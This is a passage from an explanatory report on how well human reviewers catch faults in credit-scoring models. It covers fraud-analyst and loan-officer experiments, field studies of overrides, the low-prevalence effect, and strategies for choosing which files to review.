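| Score and LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 58 seconds |
| Score and random inputs | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56 seconds |
| Score and irrelevant inputs | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62 seconds |

The score made the analysts faster and reduced false alarms without reducing the share of frauds they caught. The explanations slowed them down and produced no measurable improvement. They may have made the analysts worse at catching fraud, since the share caught was about 10 percentage points lower with each of the three real explanations. But that is only about eight of the roughly 75 frauds in a set of 500 purchases, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between any real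 explanation and the score alone.

The analysts still felt better informed with explanations. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They rated the information much lower when the explanations were random or irrelevant, so they apparently noticed that something was wrong, but they didn't escalate more purchases. A lender that expects its reviewers to stop unexplainable decisions should therefore find out both whether they recognize a bad explanation and what they do about it.

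Only three analysts took part, so one person's habits could affect the results a great deal. They saw the displays in stages, beginning with the data alone, so some of the speed gain attributed to the score may be due to practice. Unlike in their normal work, they got no feedback on their mistakes. The detection rates also measure how often analysts found fraud, not how often they caught illogical model outputs. An analyst who missed a fraud may have had no way of recognizing it, even if the model was perfectly logical.

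The design of such a test can change its conclusion. In an earlier study at the same retailer, Jesus and colleagues found that the score made analysts much less accurate and that explanations restored much of the loss. Half the purchases in their sample were fraudulent, and analysts couldn't escalate. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it's impossible to tell which change mattered. The different findings are still a reason for caution about the FCA results, since 60% of the decisions in that test were faulty.

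### The missing test of underwriters

A brief search found no published study that asked loan officers or underwriters to find faults planted in a credit model's logic. This is the largest gap in the evidence. The FCA experiment used planted faults, but its participants were not professionals. The fraud study tested professionals on a model with no planted faults.

The closest recent work, *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (January 2026), describes a language model trained to make credit decisions and explain them. Expert underwriters preferred the model's explanations to those of an untrained version for clarity, trust and relevance to risk. Their preferences are useful for designing a screen, but they are poor evidence that underwriters would catch more faults. In both the FCA experiment and the fraud study, people felt more confident with explanations that didn't improve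 their decisions.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias lowers the detection rate, while its opposite, excessive distrust, raises the false-challenge rate. But a missed fault doesn't prove automation bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake without a model. To measure the bias, researchers need a comparison group that works without the model.

The apartment experiments compared people who saw a model's estimates with people who had no model. On a real apartment with two bathrooms and one bedroom, the model's estimate was far too high, and people who saw it gave worse estimates than people who had no model. They trusted the model too much, which is automation bias. On the ten ordinary apartments, where the model was a good guide, people who saw its estimates did better than people without it. They still trusted it too little, and would have done better if they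 had simply copied its estimates.

The FCA experiment had no group that judged the applicants without seeing the algorithm's decision. Some of the 49% who failed to challenge the fifth refusal might have refused that applicant themselves, so nobody can tell how much of the 49% was due to automation bias.

When people give a number before and after seeing the model's estimate, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

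weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Suppose a reviewer at the invented lender first puts an applicant's chance of default at 5%, sees that the model says 11%, and settles on 8%. The reviewer has moved 3 of the 6 percentage points towards the model's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the reviewer ignored the model, and 1 means that they adopted its estimate. A good reviewer would have a high weight for sound outputs and a low one for faulty outputs, so the lender has to calculate the two separately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no meaningful difference in weight between people who saw the two-fact formula and people who saw only the estimates of the eight-fact model.

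Recent experiments have used similar measures on loan decisions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judge each loan application from 11 facts before getting AI help, so the researchers can see when that help changes their minds. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) measures reliance and under-reliance separately in a loan-prediction task and reports them according to whether the AI was correct.

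Explanations may harm reviewers who trust a model too much and help those who trust it too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long written explanations that seem plausible without checking them closely. It hypothesizes that such explanations could also stop people with low trust from dismissing good advice. If this is right, a lender shouldn't give every reviewer the same screen. To take invented figures, a reviewer who challenges 20% of wrong decisions and 1% of correct ones may need a warning or a requirement to judge the file first. A reviewer who challenges 80% of wrong decisions and 30% of correct ones may need better reasons to accept the model's sound decisions.

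## What human overrides have done in real lending

In live lending nobody knows beforehand which decisions are wrong, so researchers usually judge human overrides by how the loans turned out. That measure doesn't separate overrides based on extra information from those that correct a fault in the model's logic. Suppose a reviewer at the invented lender approves an applicant with a default probability of 8.5% because she has just signed a contract for a better-paid job. The model handled its inputs sensibly, but they didn't include the new job. The reviewer also approves Carla, having learned nothing new about her but noticed that she would have passed on a lower income. If both women repay, the two overrides look equally good in the lender's records.

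Correcting bad data involves some of both. A reviewer who sees Nadia's card statement adds her real limit and exposes the wrong input. Evidence that people add information is therefore some reason to expect them to correct bad data, but it's a poor guide to whether they catch faulty logic. Nearly all the field studies measure added information, and most of them look at changes to a loan's size or price, either alongside outright overrides or instead of them.

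### Adjusting a model's recommendation

The clearest test of giving lenders more freedom to depart from a model is a randomized experiment that Costello, Down and Mehta describe in *Machine + Man* (2019). They worked with Credit2B, a company that scores businesses for suppliers that sell to them on credit. Credit2B's neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time, and the company turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit limit. The experiment covered 428 suppliers, who were the lenders, and nearly 500,000 of their business customers.

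On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider that let them raise or lower a customer's recommended limit if they had private information about that customer. The other half still saw a fixed number.

Before the slider was introduced, the amount lent differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average, although about a quarter of the loans matched it almost exactly. Afterwards, the deviation grew 18% more among lenders who had the slider than among those who didn't. Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and fewer large increases, without lending more in total, and moved credit from the safest customers towards those with lower scores.

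Their customers then paid more reliably. The share of lending that went from current to late within a month fell 13% more in the slider group, and fewer debts went to collection agencies. Almost all of the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. Lenders with the slider did no better than those without it on public companies or on private ones with social media accounts. They did worse with customers that many lenders were competing for. That may have been deliberate, because the slider group's orders also rose 68% more than the other group's, and a supplier may accept late payment in return for sales.

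These results cover only two months of payments, and a payment up to 30 days late is much less serious than the failures to repay that worry a consumer lender. Credit2B didn't save the slider settings, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. The lenders also dealt with their customers regularly, whereas the invented lender's reviewers have never met Nadia. One customer, for example, had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

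### Officers with the final say

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a lender in China where officers decide every small-business loan after seeing a model's recommendation. The model draws on more than 20,000 variables. The lender randomly assigns each application to an officer, who talks online with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, usually for about 30 minutes. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

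| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (Chinese yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length of credit line | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit (Chinese yuan) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

Average profit was about 9% higher under the officers' decisions than under the model's terms, but the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. Most of the difference came from changes to the amount lent. To estimate profit under the model's terms, the researchers assumed that each borrower's chance of default would have been the same, so the comparison can't show whether officers were better than the model at predicting default.

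*Second Opinions*, a poster by Woo, Kim and Ryu at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, does address default. It uses applications to LendingClub, the US online lender, from 2007 to 2020. LendingClub randomly selected some borrowers for verification, which allowed a person to review the algorithm's decision. The study compares verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. The verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates, and the reviewers' adjustments predicted default better than the algorithm's rates did alone.

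A higher rate makes a loan harder to repay, so the adjustments might have caused the defaults they seemed to predict. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to test for this effect, and concluded that the adjustments mainly reflected risk the reviewers had recognized. They think reviewers read the same information differently from the algorithm, but reviewers may also have raised rates out of caution, so a raised rate doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer noticed anything wrong.

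### People in place of the model

Two other studies directly compare how well people and models make credit decisions. They don't measure how well people check a model's decisions.

In 2013, one of the ten largest US car lenders introduced automated underwriting alongside its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application to one or the other. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) covers about 2 million applications and the roughly 140,000 loans that resulted. Loans underwritten by humans earned a profit of 26.4%, and those underwritten by machine earned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine-underwritten loans had interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, yet their borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default.

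Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied more than 30,000 loans from another Chinese small-business lender. The lender had no scoring algorithm, and its loan officers' main decision was how much to lend. Liu trained a model on some of the loans and tested it on the rest. Liu estimated from this past data that giving larger loans to borrowers the model rated as more likely to repay would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%. The lender never used this rule.

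Liu also examined why the officers did worse. He found 147 recorded variables that helped predict repayment, but individual officers used only 25 to 56 of them. The officers also overreacted to strikingly bad figures in a business's accounts, cutting those borrowers' loans by more than the risk justified. Such figures did indicate higher risk, since 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted had them, compared with 15.8% of those who didn't.

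Loan officers were better at finding out things that weren't in the file. Liu trained a separate model to predict each officer's decisions from the recorded facts, and treated the part it couldn't explain as a measure of what the officer had learned in other ways, mainly by telephone. That part strongly predicted how the loans turned out. Seeing a striking figure led officers to misjudge the recorded facts, but it also prompted them to gather more of this other information.

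### Why the results differ

Differences in private information explain much of the contrast. Costello and colleagues found that human judgement helped most with companies that had little public information. Jansen and colleagues found that the machine's advantage was largest for complex loans, those whose outcomes were hardest to predict. These findings are compatible because a loan can be hard to predict without the underwriter knowing anything extra about it. A supplier may have visited the customer's premises, while the car lender acquired its loans through dealerships.

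Private information may also become less useful as applicants start using language models. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the research page of Tian Lu of Arizona State University, describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 small-loan applications. The researchers varied the share of applicants who used a language model. When 15% to 30% of applicants used one, evaluators approved more of those who deserved credit, and default rates did not change. When 60% to 75% used one, the applications became too similar to tell apart. Evaluators put in less effort and were more reluctant to approve loans, yet they approved more people who went on to default.

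Incentives can cancel out the benefit of human judgment. The car lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value for high-risk borrowers. Lenders competed for these loans in auctions, so an underwriter who wanted to win had a reason to favour risky borrowers just below the limit. In that range, the machine's loans had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans after 36 months, and the machine's profit advantage grew to about 28%.

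Chen, Cheng and colleagues measured how information, incentives and the officers' state of mind affected the value officers added. The last column of the table below converts their results into money. For comparison, the average officer added about 209 yuan for every 100,000 yuan lent.

| Condition | Signs the researchers used | Change in value added, per 100,000 yuan lent |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded information | Notes on business prospects, family support or the reasons for a lawsuit | 200 to 500 more |
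| Conflicting incentives | Officer and borrower from the same hometown; officer behind colleagues on approvals; applications handled in remote areas | 600 to 1,000 less |
| Distrust of the model, or fatigue | Requests for facts the model had already processed; busy hours; days around national holidays | 200 to 1,500 less |

The signs are indirect, since an officer may ask for facts again because they look wrong, as a good reviewer should. Even so, a conflict of interest could cost several times the value the average officer added. The same officers also added less value at busy times. Some were very confident in themselves, and one told the researchers that experienced officers have "better judgement than the model".

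In July 2024 the lender began judging officers on how their approved loans performed as well as on how many they approved. Afterwards, officers' use of unrecorded information helped more and conflicting incentives did less damage. But distrust and fatigue did more damage, so paying officers for better loans didn't make tired officers more careful.

The studies also differ in who could change a decision, and by how much. Some of Credit2B's lenders had to follow its recommendations closely, while others could depart from them with a senior manager's approval. The slider loosened those limits without forcing anyone to make a change. The Chinese officers had to make a final decision on every loan and write down their reasons, so even an officer with no new information could change the terms. The slider experiment measured the effect of giving suppliers more freedom, but it can't show how much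 of the difference between these studies comes from reviewers' authority to change decisions. Still, the results are good reason for lenders to be wary of letting reviewers adjust every decision when they have little private information and strong reasons to approve.

### Whether discretion brings in bias

Reviewers who can correct credit decisions can also introduce bias. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, found that human evaluators on a small-loan platform favoured women, partly from preference and partly because of beliefs about how creditworthy women were. In simulations, removing either source of bias made the decisions fairer and increased the platform's profits. Even ordinary machine-learning models trained on the evaluators' biased data were less biased than the evaluators.

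Other evidence suggests that the way a lender presents the model's output affects bias. In *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues compared loan officers who received a credit score as advice with officers who started from an algorithm's lending decision and could adjust it. The advisory score made no discernible difference to how officers treated local and nonlocal borrowers. Starting from the algorithm's decision substantially reduced the gap in how much the two groups could borrow against the value of their collateral, without widening the gap in defaults. Officers made only modest adjustments, which is a drawback for a lender that wants people to catch faults, because officers who seldom move far from the algorithm's decision will also leave its mistakes in place.

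Human involvement can reduce bias. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* also describes an experiment by Lu and Yingjie Zhang in which adding human evaluators to a machine's loan decisions narrowed gender gaps and reduced defaults. This happened only when the evaluators had both extensive information about the applicant and an explanation of the machine's output.

Discretion can also make decisions inconsistent without favouring any particular group. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, studied 37,449 risk ratings that a large US bank gave to 4,414 business customers between 2010 and 2018. Managers could change the scorecard's rating, and their changes depended partly on which manager handled the case. If reviewers at the invented lender differed in the same way, an applicant at 7.9% might get a card from one reviewer and a refusal from another.

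### The missing record of refused applicants

In all these studies, overrides that turned an approval into a rejection can't be checked against repayment, because a lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Model would approve** | The lender sees whether the borrower repays | High-side override: no repayment record |
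| **Model would refuse** | Low-side override: the lender sees whether the borrower repays | No repayment record |

Suppose reviewers at the invented lender approve 1,000 applicants whom the model would have refused. The model estimates their average default probability at 8.5%, which implies 85 defaults, but only 60 of them default. The reviewers may have picked the safer applicants, or the model may overstate the risk of everyone just above the cut-off. To find out, the lender would have to approve another 1,000 applicants at random from the same risk range. About 85 defaults in that group would show that the reviewers had skill, while about 60 would show that they had added nothing and that the model needed recalibrating.

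Suppose the reviewers refuse 1,000 applicants whom the model would have approved. The lender can't tell from its own records whether 150 of them would have defaulted, which would make the refusals look wise, or only 40, because it never made the loans. Credit bureau data may later show that some of these people repaid another lender, but people who found credit elsewhere may be safer than those who didn't, and they may have borrowed on different terms. The lender could get a proper record by overruling a small random share of its reviewers' refusals and making those loans, though some of them would default.

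Changing the size or price of a loan avoids the problem, which is one reason the slider and LendingClub studies could measure the results of cautious adjustments as well as generous ones. When a supplier halved a customer's credit limit, the customer still had bills to pay, so there was still a repayment record to check. The car lender's random assignment helps in another way, by showing which process produced the better set of loans, although it can't show whether any particular refusal was a mistake.

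The Chinese study's data include loans that officers approved against the model's advice but none that they refused against it, because privacy rules prevented the lender from keeping information about rejected applications. Chen, Cheng and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't affect their conclusions, because officers rarely refused a loan that the model recommended. That may be true at this lender, but it would be a risky assumption at one with more cautious reviewers.

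The missing records may make reviewers more cautious. If a reviewer approves someone against the model's advice and that person defaults, the lender's figures show the mistake, but they don't show when a reviewer wrongly refuses someone. A lender that judges its reviewers by defaults alone therefore gives them a reason to refuse. At the US bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied, managers raised the estimated risk more often than they lowered it, and the bank judged them by how much risk it took on. The managers may have been right about those customers, but the incentive would have pushed them to raise the estimates even if they were wrong.

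### Evidence on catching faults

Some adjustments might correct for weaknesses in the model. Harding and Vasconcelos trained algorithms to predict the managers' final ratings, with more than 95% accuracy. The customers' financial figures mattered most, while qualitative information, such as the quality of a company's management, mattered less. They suggest that managers were partly making up for a scorecard that didn't allow enough for differences between industries.

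If so, the managers had found a fault, but they were correcting it one customer at a time. Repeated corrections are a reason to consider changing the model, but a model that simply copies the reviewers' adjustments will also copy their mistakes. Harding and Vasconcelos didn't test whether the adjustments were right. Their data contained only 359 defaults, and the bank often renegotiated loans before they failed.

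*The Power of Disagreement*, an experiment by Lu, Hongchang Wang and Zhang, provides the closest field evidence on illogical outputs. Evaluators judged each loan application on their own, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Showing the rationale increased this benefit when evaluators had plenty of information and reduced it when they had little.

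In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview about the experiment, Lu says the algorithm was already highly accurate and the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Evaluators who disagreed with it too often made decisions worse. They were most likely to disagree, and to be right, when its output seemed contradictory, for example when the factors in its rationale didn't fit together. Seeing the rationale helped people choose better cases to disagree on, though it didn't make them disagree much more often. The main benefit was fewer wrongful refusals, without a significant increase in risky approvals.

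This is encouraging, because evaluators in real lending noticed something odd about an output and acted on it to good effect. But the researchers judged the overrides by whether the final decisions were right. They didn't plant faults or test whether the algorithm had broken a stated rule, so the experiment can't show how often people detect logical inconsistencies. An output can also be illogical without appearing to contradict itself. Carla's attribution looked ordinary when the software compared her with people who earned £30,000, and a reviewer watching for contradictions would have let her refusal stand.

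## Choosing which cases to review, and how many

A reviewer can correct a refusal like Carla's only if they see her file, and at some lenders no person sees most files. Upstart (2026), a US company that supplies lending models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported 574,089 loans in the third quarter of 2026. It says that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* gives 91% for the third quarter of 2025. Both percentages count only loans that borrowers received, so they don't show how many refusals a person looked at, and they leave out anything the banks' own staff did.

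*When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023), a study by the German financial supervisor BaFin, found that some banks had fully automated their instalment loans. Employees usually took part only when the client was new, and even then they might just document the rating, confirm the terms and enter them in the contract. BaFin found no full automation in building finance, where employees still checked the data and the value of the property. Business loans above a risk threshold needed a second vote and an employee's involvement. These banks focused human review on the loans that could lose them the most money, which aren't necessarily the loans the model is most likely to get wrong.

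### The cost of reviewing every file

Reviewing all 1,000,000 of the hypothetical lender's applications at six minutes each would take 100,000 hours. That is a year's work for about 60 full-time staff, if each spends 1,650 hours a year on files. A large lender might be able to afford this, but it would also have to deal with the reviewers' findings.

Suppose that 0.2% of the lender's decisions, or 2,000 a year, have a logic fault. (The 2% in the earlier example included bad data.) Suppose also that reviewers have a detection rate of 51% and a false-challenge rate of 5%. The 51% is the rate at which participants in the FCA experiment challenged the refusal that ignored a £280,000 income. The other assumptions are invented, and so are the results below.

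If the reviewers checked every decision, they would catch 1,020 faults and wrongly challenge 49,900 sound decisions. Looking into the nearly 51,000 challenges, at half an hour each, would take another 15 people.

A random 2% sample is much cheaper. It contains 20,000 files and takes 2,000 hours, a little more than one person's working year. About 40 of the files are faulty. Reviewers catch about 20 of them and raise about 1,000 false challenges, so only 2% of their challenges are right. The percentage is the same as for a full review, because it doesn't depend on the size of the sample:

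share of challenges that are right = qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

Here q is the share of reviewed files that are faulty, d is the detection rate and f is the false-challenge rate. With q at 0.2%, better detection hardly helps, because even reviewers who caught every fault would be right in only about 4% of their challenges. Cutting the false-challenge rate to 1% instead would raise that figure to about 9%. The lender can gain far more by raising q, which means reviewing files that are more likely to be faulty.

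### Reviewing the files that tests flag

Suppose the lender's automatic tests flag 5,000 files, of which 1,500 are faulty. The same reviewers would catch about 765 faults and raise 175 false challenges, so 81% of their challenges would be right. This would take them 500 hours, a quarter of the time the random sample takes.

The figure of 1,500 is a generous assumption. It means that the tests find three-quarters of all faulty decisions and that nearly a third of the decisions they flag are faulty. The next table keeps the reviewers the same and changes only the quality of the flags.

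| Faulty files among the 5,000 flagged | Faults caught | False challenges | Share of challenges that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 765 | 175 | 81% |
| 500 | 255 | 225 | 53% |
| 100 | 51 | 245 | 17% |
| 10 (no better than random) | 5 | 250 | 2% |

Flags can be poor because a rule is wrong, as the income rule might be for contractors, or because its tolerance is so tight that the software reports trivial changes. Reviewers may also behave differently when they know a file is flagged. If they wrongly challenged 20% of sound files instead of 5%, they would raise 700 false challenges, and even with the best flags only about half their challenges would be right.

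Even in the first row, reviewers pass 735 faulty files that the software had already flagged. The lender could reduce that number by showing the reviewer which rule the output broke, with Ben's result beside Carla's. It should also have model reviewers look at the flags in groups, because correcting one shared fault could resolve many of them.

### How many reviews it takes to notice a fault

A lender may care less about catching every faulty decision than about finding out that a fault exists, which requires a reviewer to notice it only once.

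Let p be the share of decisions that the fault affects. A randomly chosen file is faulty with probability p, and the reviewer notices the fault with probability d, so the chance that any one review reveals it is pd. The chance that a review doesn't reveal it is 1 − pd. If the reviews are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − pd)^n. The chance of noticing the fault at least once is therefore:

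1 − (1 − pd)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 divided by pd. With a detection rate of 50%, that gives:

| Share of decisions affected | Decisions affected a year | Reviews needed | Hours at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2,000 | about 3,000 | 300 |
| 0.02% | 200 | about 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.005% | 50 | about 120,000 | 12,000 |

Random review is a reasonable way to find common faults, but finding rare ones takes a great deal of reviewers' time. Finding a fault that affects 50 people a year would occupy more than seven full-time reviewers.

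In the first row, reviewers would see about six faulty files and challenge three of them, but they would also raise about 150 false challenges. Unless someone investigates every challenge, the three valid ones could easily be overlooked.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers detect rare faults at the same rate as common ones, and that each review is an independent chance to notice a fault.

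### People miss more when errors are rare

Three of the five decisions in the FCA experiment were wrong, compared with one in 500 at the invented lender. Psychologists have found that people tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which 1% to 30% of the images contained a target and searches in which about half did. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. In some of the studies the paper cites, rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

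The usual way to separate willingness from ability is to calculate a person's sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false-challenge rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A reviewer who catches 51% of faults and wrongly challenges 5% of sound files has a sensitivity of 0.03 − (−1.64), or 1.67. One who catches 35% and wrongly challenges 2% has the same sensitivity, because −0.38 − (−2.05) is also 1.67. If the rarity of faults made the invented lender's reviewers more reluctant to object, they could go from the first pair of rates to the second without becoming worse at judging files. They would then catch 14 faults instead of 20 in the random sample of 20,000, and would need about 4,300 reviews instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of noticing a fault that affects 0.2% of decisions.

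Experience doesn't seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners showed the effect.

The size of the effect in credit review is harder to estimate. In most of the studies, the rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images, at least ten times as often as the invented lender's faults. The effect grew as targets became rarer, so it might be larger at a lender. But smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals favored striking results. The effect was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and credit reviewers rarely get such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead widened a category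 as it became rarer, including things they had previously left out. A reviewer who rarely sees a real fault might likewise start to challenge harmless oddities.

People can miss rare targets even when they get no feedback as they work. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The students practised with feedback and then worked without it, but the researchers told them what share of the cells was cancerous. When the share was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Credit reviewers usually know that faults are rare, and that alone may make them miss more.

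The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one increased detection, by interrupting the search with short periods in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also produced more false alarms.

Epping and colleagues found a similar result in a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. In every condition, 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. People also labelled other images, mixed in with these, and were told the right answer afterwards. When 20% of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. When 50% of the feedback images did, people missed fewer but raised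 more false alarms.

This is another argument for choosing files that are likely to be faulty. In the queue of flagged files, 30% have a fault, so reviewers have more reason to stay alert than they do with a random sample. But none of these studies tested that on credit files, and the benefit would disappear if the flags were poor.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

A detection rate of 50% could mean that every reviewer has an even chance of noticing every fault, or that all reviewers notice the same half of the kinds of fault and miss the rest. The formula is right only in the first case. In the second, 3,000 reviews would almost certainly reveal a fault of a kind that reviewers notice, but would never reveal one of a kind they miss. A lender that doesn't know which kind it has would therefore have about a 50% chance of finding the fault, and more reviews would barely raise that chance.

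Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. The FCA participants challenged the wrong input far more often than the ignored factor, so detection depends on the type of fault. Carla's case is close to the extreme, because the fault can't be seen from her file alone.

A second reviewer also adds less when both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If two reviewers each caught 51% of the faults and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 76%. If they missed exactly the same faults, the second would catch nothing new. Either way, the second review takes time and may add false challenges, which could rise from 5% to almost 10% of sound files.

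Taking the majority view of several reviewers can make them miss more faults. If each of three people independently notices a fault with probability x, the chance that at least two notice it is x³ + 3x²(1 − x), which is lower than x whenever x is below 50%. The students who looked for rare cancerous cells noticed 48.9% of them on average, so a majority of three such people would notice about 48.4%, even if their mistakes were independent. Epping and colleagues found that the majority view of seven students missed more of the cancerous cells than an individual did on average.

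A lender that uses several reviewers should therefore investigate a challenge from any one of them. This limits how many reviewers it can use, because seven who each wrongly challenged 5% of sound files, independently of one another, would together challenge 30% of them. Having two people check the file in different ways would work better. For example, one could judge the application before seeing the model's output, while the other looked at how the output changed when the software altered the inputs.

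### Five ways to choose files

Each way of choosing files leaves some faults outside the queue.

| Files chosen | Faults it can bring to a reviewer | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Any kind, in proportion to how common it is | Rare faults, unless the sample is very large |
| Near the cut-off | Small errors that change the decision | Large errors that move applicants well past the cut-off |
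| With uncertain estimates | Groups with few past borrowers | Confident estimates that are wrong |
| From unusual applicants | Combinations of facts that the model has rarely met | Faults that affect ordinary applicants, and false data that looks ordinary |
| With rule violations | Breaches of the lender's written rules | Bad data, wrong explanations and faults that no rule covers |

Choosing files near the cut-off makes sense because a small error there can change the decision. Both Ben, at 7.4%, and Carla, at 8.9%, are inside the invented lender's referral band of 7% to 9%. But if the model puts someone's chance of default at 20% when it is really 3%, the file falls outside the band and reviewers don't see it, even though an error that large would be the easiest to recognize.

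An estimate near the cut-off isn't necessarily uncertain. To measure uncertainty, the lender could train 20 versions of the model on different samples of past borrowers and measure how much their estimates for each applicant differ. If the data included very few high earners in new jobs, the estimates for Carla might differ widely, and her file would go to a reviewer.

All 20 versions might put Nadia between 10.5% and 11.5% (invented figures), because the training data includes thousands of borrowers who used 95% of their card limits. But Nadia's actual card use isn't 95%, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is right for her. The versions also agree when a fault comes from the training data as a whole, since every version learns it. A referral rule that relies on the model's own uncertainty will miss outputs that are confident but wrong.

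Choosing unusual applicants has a similar weakness, because the software can identify them only from the recorded facts. Nadia's false record looks like many real ones, so it wouldn't stand out. A person with an unusual file may also be getting a sensible decision, which the review would delay.

Rule violations are the best reason to refer a file like Carla's, but the tests can find only faults that someone has thought to describe. Random selection is the only one of the five methods that doesn't depend on someone's idea of where the faults are, and the only one that lets the lender estimate how common faults are across all its decisions. If 30% of the flagged files are faulty, the lender still can't tell how many of the other 995,000 are.

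### The traffic-light process at German banks

German banks use a referral rule based on the system's own doubt. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied it through 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked at lenders. The process covers consumer loans of up to about €1 million. Software combines the bank's own data with an external credit score, usually from SCHUFA, and shows one of three lights:

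- Green means that the front-desk employee should generally approve the loan.
- Red means that the employee should reject it.
- Yellow means that the system has no clear recommendation, and the case goes to a risk analyst.

The front-desk employee can add a recommendation to a yellow case, but it doesn't bind the analyst. With a clear green or red light, the employee has in effect no discretion, according to Züger, Mahlow and colleagues' longer report in German, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025). The screen doesn't automatically show the score behind the light, and employees can look it up but usually don't. Someone more senior reconsiders a red light only if the employee spots an exceptional case or the customer expressly asks.

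The analysts see the rating and everything else the bank knows about the customer, and they can approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating. They typically decide one or two cases a day. If 60,000 people a year fell into the invented lender's referral band, the lender would need about 136 analysts reviewing two cases a day each, or four reviewers spending six minutes on each case. Half a day is too long to spend on a credit card application, but the comparison shows how few cases a lender can refer if it wants each one reviewed thoroughly.

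Züger and colleagues recommend this kind of escalation as good practice for complex decisions. They didn't measure whether the analysts made better decisions than the system, so their study is better evidence of how escalation works in practice than of whether it improves decisions. Like every rule based on uncertainty, the yellow light also doesn't flag cases where the system is confident but wrong. Nadia would get a red light, and no analyst would see her file unless she or the front-desk employee objected. If she applied online, there might be no employee to object.

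The exceptions the experts described show why that employee matters. One customer had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. People without an income are common, so a search for unusual files might not have found him either. It took someone who knew his circumstances to see that the rating didn't fit. In another case, a caseworker told an adviser to process a mortgage by hand because the applicants were on parental leave.

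Discretion worked against some customers too. An adviser described credit staff who turned down a sound business because another of the bank's borrowers in the same industry had once defaulted.

The banks' systems followed rules that managers had set and, according to the experts, didn't use machine learning. (BaFin reports machine learning in German lending, but defines the term broadly enough to include logistic regression.) Some employees who worked with the software still believed it was AI. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from the institute that ran the study, warns that staff who don't understand a system may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much. Both problems would be harder to avoid with a learned model.

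### Dividing up the reviewers' time

Each way of choosing files misses something, so a lender should combine several. Suppose the invented lender can pay for 20,000 reviews a year. It could use 5,000 for rule violations and 3,000 for a mixture of uncertain estimates, unusual applicants and files near the cut-off. It could use the remaining 12,000 for a random sample of the files that the tests didn't flag.

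The random sample has to be that large because the tests have already picked out 1,500 of the 2,000 faulty decisions, leaving only 500 among the other 995,000 files, or about 0.05%. If reviewers notice half the faulty files they see, the lender needs about 12,000 reviews for a 95% chance of noticing at least one. Reviewers would see about six faulty files, notice three and raise some 600 false challenges. This is a very inefficient way to correct decisions, but without it the lender would have little idea of what its tests were missing.

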